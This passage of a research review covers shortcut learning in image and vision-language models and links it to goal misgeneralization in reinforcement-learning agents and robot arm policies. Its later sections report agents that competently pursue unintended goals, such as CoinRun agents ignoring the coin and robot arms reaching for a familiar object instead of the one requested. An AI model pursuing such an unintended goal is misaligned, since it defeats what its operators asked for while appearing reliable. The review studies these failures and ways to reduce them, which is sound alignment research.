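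They then looked for images that matched a class name strongly but did not belong to the class, and flagged any component whose influence was more than three standard deviations above its average for that class. They checked the flagged components by hand and found 232 kinds of failure. Two thirds came from language, with 76 from words with two meanings (such as "crane") and 78 from compound nouns. Another 57 were visual shortcuts, and 21 involved text in the image.

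Dreyer and colleagues compared models by how often each ranked a true image of the class above a misleading one. Larger models consistently did better, but text in images and ambiguous words still caused failures. Longer, more descriptive prompts helped, especially with failures caused by text in images.

The improvement with size is uncertain because the comparison isn't even. The team found the failures in one medium-sized model, ViT-B/16, which biases the test against that model. The largest model, ViT-H/14, was also trained on a different dataset, DFN-5B. Even if larger models do rank images better, they may be either dropping the shortcut or outweighing it, since stronger evidence for the true object raises its image above the misleading one even if the shortcut keeps its full influence. Measuring the influence of the same misleading cue in models of different sizes would distinguish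 these explanations. The largest model's components also covered over 20% more distinct concepts than ViT-B/16's, and a wider range of features can include new shortcuts as well as better object evidence.

A classifier fitted on top of an encoder can restore the influence of a weak cue. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a medical version of CLIP to detect melanoma, and found that it associated red background colouring with harmless skin. Adding red to the images cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Randomly varying the red component while fitting the classifier reduced this drop from about 21 points to 5, without any change to the encoder.

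### The watermark on the carton

ImageNet's training photographs of cardboard cartons often carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but its validation photographs of them never do. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that models use the watermark as a cue for cartons. They overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image and measured how much accuracy fell across all 1,000 classes and how it changed on cartons.

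| Model | Learned from | Overall loss with watermark (points) | Added probability of "carton", all images (points) | Accuracy gain on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with altered textures | 17.3 | 4.91 | 52 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 8.7 | 1.20 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 4.9 | 0.03 | 12 |
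| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 3.6 | 0.03 | 16 |

The CLIP models fit the third outcome well. The watermark almost never makes them label a picture of something else as a carton, but it still helps them recognise real cartons. They use it as weak evidence, which the visible features of a goldfish or a pencil sharpener easily outweigh. The two transformers trained on ImageNet show a similar pattern. The larger one loses less overall but gains as much on cartons.

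Part of the overall loss comes from covering the middle of the picture, so it overstates the shortcut's effect. The carton figures are rough because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and the difference between the two CLIP models is just two photographs.

Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on cartons in LAION, which would explain why training on LAION didn't remove the watermark cue. A web collection can be a thousand times larger than ImageNet and still contain the same correlation.

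### Does suppressing one shortcut strengthen another?

The paper's title refers to the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes the next pop up. The paper claims that when a method suppresses one shortcut, reliance on another can grow. In the table, training on altered textures makes texture a poor guide, and the watermark's effect on cartons rises from 40 points to 52. That increase amounts to six photographs, and the altered-texture model is also much less accurate in general (60.1% on ImageNet against 76.1%).

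The same researchers built UrbanCars, where a car's background and a nearby object can mislead a model separately. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars images, where each cue agrees with the car 95% of the time. Gaps are measured relative to accuracy on images with the same mix of groups as the training set.

| Training method | Accuracy, familiar mix | Background gap | Nearby-object gap | Gap when both conflict |
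|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Sebra, a method for reducing shortcuts, shrinks the background gap but widens the nearby-object gap. This may not be a whac-a-mole effect, because the nearby-object gap is measured on images where the background still matches the car and helps the model recognize it. A model that stops using the background loses that help, so a conflicting object lowers its accuracy more, even if the object has no more influence than before.

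The invented model can estimate this roughly. If c is the weight of the nearby object, accuracy is Φ(a − b + c) when only the background conflicts, Φ(a + b − c) when only the object does, and Φ(a − b − c) when both do. Solving for a, b and c gives these values.

| Training method | Car evidence (a) | Background weight (b) | Nearby-object weight (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
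| Sebra | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The fit predicts 98.6% accuracy on the familiar mix for standard training and 91.4% for Sebra, close to the reported figures. It suggests that Sebra reduced the weight of both cues, and that its nearby-object gap grew because it had weaker evidence from the car and less help from the background. Setting b to zero in the standard model, with a and c unchanged, would triple the nearby-object gap to about 30 points.

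Sebra's results on the two larger gaps vary by 7 or 8 points between training runs, so the exact weights mean little, but the objection doesn't depend on them. A growing gap for the second cue is weak evidence that it has replaced the first unless the test also includes images where the first cue no longer helps. ShortcutProbe's small gaps also show that suppressing one shortcut doesn't have to strengthen another.

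### Objects that usually appear together

A nearby object can also mislead a model that has had no special training. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M. They measured each pair by its *pointwise mutual information*,

PMI = ln( P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ).

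Suppose "chair" and "table" each appear in 1 in 100 captions. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 in 10,000. If they actually appear together in 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because models also do worse on rare objects, whatever is next to them.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second object, and tested how accurately CLIP-style models identified the ImageNet object. Of four models trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs, the smallest, ViT-B/32, was 14.8 points less accurate on the 5% of object pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the highest. The gap was only slightly smaller, at 13.4 points, for the largest, EVA01-g/14, even though it also divides images into finer patches.

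This supports the view that larger models still use the cue, and the object evidence outweighs it only slightly. The image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each photograph. Accuracy was still up to 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with the main one.

Fine-tuning on pasted pictures reduced that gap from 10 points to 1 but hardly changed the pattern on the generated images. The models had learned to handle pasted objects without becoming less sensitive to unusual combinations of objects in general. The pattern also carries over to LLaVA. It answered questions about commonly paired things more accurately, and it tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned such a pair, even when that was wrong.

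### SpuriVerse: shortcuts in multimodal models

Nobody can list all the correlations in a multimodal language model's training data, so in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model's mistakes. They took 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o, and then people, picked out those where a misleading feature seemed responsible. For example, an open umbrella might make a model call a sunny day rainy. For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate with the feature present.

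The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 questions about real pictures and 1,240 about generated pictures that contain the misleading feature. The comparison set is 1,240 ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
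| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

The larger Llama does better on ordinary questions and worse on misleading ones, as would be expected if it relied more on shortcuts. But the difference on the original pictures is only eight questions, and the two Qwen models don't show the same pattern. It is safer to conclude only that adding parameters to these families didn't reduce their reliance on shortcuts.

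It is harder to say how much the shortcuts lower accuracy. GPT-4o's 15.3% is low by design, because it had already failed every one of these questions. Ordinary questions are a poor baseline because they were not chosen for being hard. Features can also pass the selection rule by chance. If a feature had no effect and each model was right half the time, at least one of the three models would still show a 30-point drop on ten images in about a third of cases.

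Changing the instructions gives better evidence. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, its score on the generated pictures rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, and its score on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. GPT-4o evidently had the information it needed for many of the pictures but had given more weight to the misleading feature.

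They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the misleading features and tested it on others. Training on generated pictures raised its accuracy on original pictures with new features from 35.2% to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. But the most obvious feature points to a wrong answer in all of these training pictures, so the model could also succeed by avoiding whatever answer that feature suggests. That would be a new shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary pictures, where the obvious answer is usually right. The fine-tuned model did get about 14% worse on ordinary questions. The two explanations could both be partly true, and training on a mix of helpful and misleading features would help distinguish them.

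### A cue that has spread through the network

Some researchers try to remove a cue inside the model instead of in the photograph. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, show why this can fail. They ran a classifier on a photograph and on a copy without the cue, such as a car with and without a cow beside it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at the cow's location with those from the copy and measured how much of the cow's effect disappeared:

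W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cow).

If the score for "country car" is 10 with the cow and 6 without it, and replacing the vectors at an early layer lowers it to 7, then W is 0.75. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 9.6, W is 0.1.

In ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, W typically fell to a low value 57% to 66% of the way through the network and stayed there. By then, other parts of the network already held information about the cow. The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", but only the cow's local vectors are removed, and the cow itself stays in the photograph throughout.

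Wang and Lu don't compare model sizes and examine only photographs where the cue mattered, so they can't show how often larger models drop a cue. Their result does affect how to read other tests, because a cue that seems unused may only have moved. For example, the patch-blocking test in *Concept Regions Matter* would miss background information that had already spread to the object's patches.

### Why varied data should weaken a shortcut

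The invented model gives a simple reason to expect removal, or something near it. Suppose that the background agrees with the object in a share p of the training photographs. Average accuracy is then pΦ(a + b) + (1 − p)Φ(a − b). Setting its slope with respect to b to zero gives the background weight that maximises it:

b = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2a).

| Background agrees (p) | Object evidence (a) | Best background weight (b) | Accuracy when the background conflicts |
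|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.47 | 32% |
| 75% | 1 | 0.55 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 95% | 3 | 0.49 | 99% |

More varied photographs lower p, and when p reaches 50%, the background is useless as a cue. Better object evidence also lowers the best weight for the background, but never to zero while the background remains informative. Training for average accuracy therefore favors using a shortcut less as the model improves, but not dropping it entirely. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, where relying on a spurious feature can improve results on data like the training set.

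The formula assumes that the model always recognises the background correctly. A larger model may get better at recognising both dogs and seas, and can then give the sea more weight, as in the first invented example. Collecting more photographs does not by itself change p. If the next billion pictures of seals also show them in water, the cue stays as reliable as before. This fits the evidence that a collection's contents affect robustness more than its size.

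### Why a larger model can keep the shortcut

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that increasing model size can raise error on the group a model classifies worst. They trained networks of increasing width to distinguish blonde from non-blonde hair in CelebA, where blonde men are rare, and gave small groups extra weight so that each group counted equally. Although average error fell with width, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to more than 60% in the widest ones. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

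The proposed explanation depends on memorisation. Suppose that 1,000 training photographs include 50 with a misleading background and 200 others in which the bird is hard to identify. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and errors on the 50 count extra in training, so it has to learn to identify the bird. A large model can get every training photograph right either by using the background and memorising the 50 or by using the bird and memorising the 200. Training tends to favour the solution with smaller parameter values, and memorising more photographs requires larger ones, so the model tends to rely on the background. Memorising the 50 doesn't help it classify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

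Sagawa and colleagues prove, in a simplified linear version of the problem, that the squared size of the weights needed for the background solution grows with the number of exceptions, while the squared size needed for the object solution grows with the size of the whole training set. Under their conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a small one misclassifies less than a quarter.

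By the same argument, size should help if better features left only 20 birds hard to identify, because using the bird would then take less memorisation than using the background. In the simulations, larger models also did better on the worst group once all groups were the same size. Without the extra weight on small groups, models of every size did badly on CelebA and Waterbirds, so small size alone does not prevent the problem.

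This theory probably applies little to CLIP-style pretraining, because a model that sees each of several billion pairs only a few times is unlikely to memorise most of the exceptions. It applies more directly when someone fine-tunes a large model on a small labelled set until it gets every example right. In that situation, Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding images until the groups were the same size worked much better than giving the rare group more weight. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all of them.

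## From image shortcuts to goal misgeneralization

A shortcut can cause a classifier to give a wrong label, or an *agent*, which takes a series of actions, to carry out an entire task that nobody wanted. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the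 monsters.

The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either behavior.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that share reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere.

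An agent that ignores the coin still touches it often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A better check is to make the coin invisible. When Shah and colleagues did this, their agent's reward hardly changed, so it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident.

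It is also hard to say exactly which wrong goal the agent had learned. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone looking only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

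### What the definition requires

Under the definition that Shah and colleagues give, goal misgeneralization has three conditions in the new setting:

- The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A model is "capable" of a task here if a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning would make it do the task well, with far less effort than training it from scratch. "Goal" only describes behaviour, so a model can have a goal without a desire for it or an internal representation of it.

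They illustrate this with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles while its reward fell further and further below zero.

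Langosco and colleagues use a broader definition that requires goal-directed behaviour and low reward, but not the ability to achieve the intended goal. They mention that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar position. Such an agent would meet their definition if it ran competently to the end of the level, but it would meet the narrower definition only if brief tuning could fix its recognition. The difference matters for any comparison with vision models, because image tests measure recognition.

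### The argument from vision

The results on image models suggest an argument about larger agents:

1. Training often leaves an intended rule and an unintended rule in agreement.
2. Scale adds cases that separate the rules where such cases are common.
3. Where they are rare, the conflict stays unresolved.
4. A larger system can therefore look reliable and still follow the unintended rule in the rare conflicts.

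*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the situation in the first premise *goal-environment ambiguity*. Some of the best evidence for it comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that build on pretrained vision-language models to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions. This model succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received them. The training and test scenes were so alike that the image alone usually indicated the task. This shows that the two rules nearly agree, but not which one the ordinary version learned.

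*APT* (2026), a paper on training such policies, derives a limit on how much ignoring the instruction can cost:

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Here a is the action, v the view, ℓ the instruction, and H the uncertainty that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. Suppose each scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. The right-hand side is then about 0.06 (in natural-log units), so the best policy that ignores instructions has a training loss at most 0.06 higher than the best policy that uses them. The bound shows that the unintended rule adds little to the training loss even when the two rules only nearly agree, so the first premise can still hold in large collections, where perfect agreement is rare. *APT* adds that training favours the vision-only policy because it is simpler, but the bound doesn't prove this.

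CoinRun supports the second premise, and so do the image experiments in which changing the source of the data helped more than adding data of the same kind. But a larger collection may not contain more separating cases, and adding parameters adds none. LAION, for example, turned out to contain watermarked cartons too. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) raised the number of camera viewpoints in a robot's training data from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero because the added variety had created a new shortcut.

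*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) supports the third premise with a proof and experiments. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in a share α of training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 in each conflicting level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at this one.

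In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse was trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In another version, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to stop the mouse from heading for the dish instead of the cheese.

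The proof shows only that this failure is possible, and the experiments give no single threshold that applies to other systems. Training for much longer helped slightly in the mazes with the dish. More importantly, a developer can make rare conflicts common during training. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. An agent that always runs to the corner may have an average regret of only 0.001, but its regret is close to 1 in the levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that keeps selecting high-regret levels for training. Their strongest version prevented the failure at every non-zero share of conflict levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. However, it used the exact best achievable reward, which can be calculated in a small maze but not in most real tasks. With estimated rewards, the same method did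 worse than ordinary training in a harder game with keys and chests.

The conclusion fits the image models that still use a misleading cue but usually outweigh it with other cues. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect a worse outcome in agents that plan. If an agent's estimate of what is rewarding is biased, a better model of the world would help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

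But the premises establish only that this can happen. A cue that is usually outweighed by evidence from the object is also different from a rule that the system follows whenever the two conflict. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are little evidence of how likely the failure is. They also note that scale often improves robustness and call for studies of how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

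### Where the comparison with images is weak

If a model calls an overturned chair a stool, it may be unable to recognise the chair. A goal explains the mistake only if some other rule, such as "name whatever usually stands on a lawn", also predicts the model's other answers.

Shah and colleagues count some image shortcuts as goal misgeneralization. One example is a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolf photographs contained snow. They interpret the classifier as having the goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and say it is difficult to separate capability from goals in supervised learning. The brief-tuning test gives mixed results. Changing the prompt was enough to improve GPT-4o's answers on SpuriVerse, which suggests a wrong rule. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer recovered only part of the performance it lost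 on ObjectNet, which looks more like missing ability.

A classifier also gives one answer per image instead of acting, so it has no other behaviour that could show its competence. The CoinRun agent shows its competence by dodging monsters and its wrong goal by where it goes. An agent's mistakes can also build on one another. In the sphere task, following the bad partner earned far less reward than moving at random.

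After pretraining, agents usually train further on demonstrations or with rewards, which can change the rule they follow. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new conditions. It tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 new environments each. Later training could remove a shortcut from pretraining or, as in Park and colleagues' texture experiments, teach a new one.

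### Separating lost competence from a wrong target

Suppose a robot arm learned to pick up a can of soup in a particular scene, and someone now tells it to pick up the tomato sauce beside the can. Two trials are informative, one with both items in reach and one with the soup removed.

| Both items present | Soup removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the soup | Picks up the sauce | Wrong target, with the needed ability intact |
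| Picks up the soup | Fails to pick up the sauce | Wrong target, but the needed ability may be missing |
| Drops or misses both | Fails to pick up the sauce | Lost competence |

The success rate for the sauce would be zero in all three rows of the first trial. The test also needs a third item, because an arm that reaches at random will sometimes pick up the soup.

Langosco and colleagues turn the same idea into a calculation by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, they tested a path that led to the goal's old position. Its negative log probability was 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the arbitrary one, so the path was about 8 million times more probable under the first. For a policy that got stuck, the figures were 72 under the goal-directed explanation and 69 under the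 arbitrary one, slightly favouring the latter. The method requires a list of possible goals, so it quickly becomes impractical outside small environments.

### Camera and background changes in robot policies

VLAs are the closest real test of the argument because they act and they inherit the kind of vision encoder evaluated in image tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, in seven ways. The table gives success rates for some of the policies. The camera change moves only the external camera, not the one on the arm's wrist.

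| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Background changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 92.5% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.5% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 63.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |

Moving the camera usually does far more damage than changing the background, including in some newer policies. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 94.1% with changed backgrounds but 60.9% with a moved camera. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses 1.1 points when the background changes and falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. But a small loss on the background test doesn't show that a policy is free of background shortcuts, because the test gives the table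 and the scene new textures, which don't suggest a different task. This is closer to showing an image model a dog on an unfamiliar carpet than a dog in the sea.

Training on more viewpoints seems to help a great deal. In *G³VLA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-rendered 500 demonstrations from 16 camera positions, without adding any demonstrations, and trained π0 on them as a baseline. It succeeded in 86.1% of trials from the trained viewpoints and 80.6% from eight new ones. This is a drop of 5.5 points, compared with 78.4 for π0 in *LIBERO-Plus*, although the two tests use different tasks and camera positions. Success fell to 68.3% from the hardest new viewpoint, which was low, distant and far to one side.

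These camera failures look mostly like lost competence. When Peng and colleagues also gave π0 the exact position and optics of each camera, success from new viewpoints rose to 87.0%. In a separate test on standard LIBERO tasks, giving that version random camera data lowered its success from 87.0% to 79.2%, so it was using the geometry. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) attributes the problem to a disturbed mapping from perception to action, and its policy reached 69.7% under camera changes by expressing movements in a different frame of reference. Neither remedy changes what the arm is supposed to pick up. Still, some of the failures could have been skilful grasps of the wrong thing, because success rates don't record how the arm failed.

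### Reaching for the wrong object

Tests that change the instruction provide much better evidence that a policy has learned the wrong target. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks, and performance dropped sharply only on a set of long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. Inspection of individual trials showed that the policies still tended to carry out the original task.

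*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) recorded where the arm tried to grasp. With the familiar instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a new instruction, they were spread around both the requested object and the training object, and with no instruction they mostly went to the training object. The policies' score for following the instruction to the right object averaged 39.0% with the training objects in the scene and 64.4% without them, and task success was twice as high without them. So in at least some trials, the policies were able to follow the instruction but went for the training object instead. This meets all three of Shah and colleagues' conditions.

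It is weaker evidence of a goal than CoinRun, because an arm in a nearly unchanged scene can reach the old object by repeating a memorised movement. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, since agents otherwise tend to memorise action sequences. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target object, which suggests that some policies had learned a location rather than an object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a related pattern in which the instruction triggers a familiar trajectory regardless of what the camera shows. Moving the soup while asking for the sauce would help distinguish a learned goal from a memorised movement. The arm is pursuing the soup if it reaches for it in the new location, and repeating a movement if it reaches for the spot where the soup used to be.

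Changing the camera viewpoint can also make a robot do the wrong task if its training data paired each task with one viewpoint. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm, with one task filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they gave the instruction for the second task with the camera at viewpoint A, the arm tended to do the first task. Human raters scored this tendency at 0.6, where 0 means no reliance on the shortcut, and the arm completed the correct task in 20% of trials. π0 learned this shortcut from a small amount of new data even though it had already trained on large robot datasets.

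Adding a third task, filmed from both viewpoints, was the most effective remedy. In the original data, the viewpoint gives one bit of information about the task, enough to choose between the two. If the third task makes up half of the new data, this falls to half a bit. The score for doing the wrong task fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. The remaining quarter of trials failed without any sign of the old shortcut, so lack of skill explains them better than a wrong target does.

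*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes differences in robustness to how a policy uses the signal from its vision-language model, rather than to the model itself. This resembles the multimodal models whose encoders represent an object's orientation but whose answers don't reflect it. If this explanation is right, a larger pretrained model could recognise the tomato sauce from every angle and the robot arm could still pick up the soup instead.
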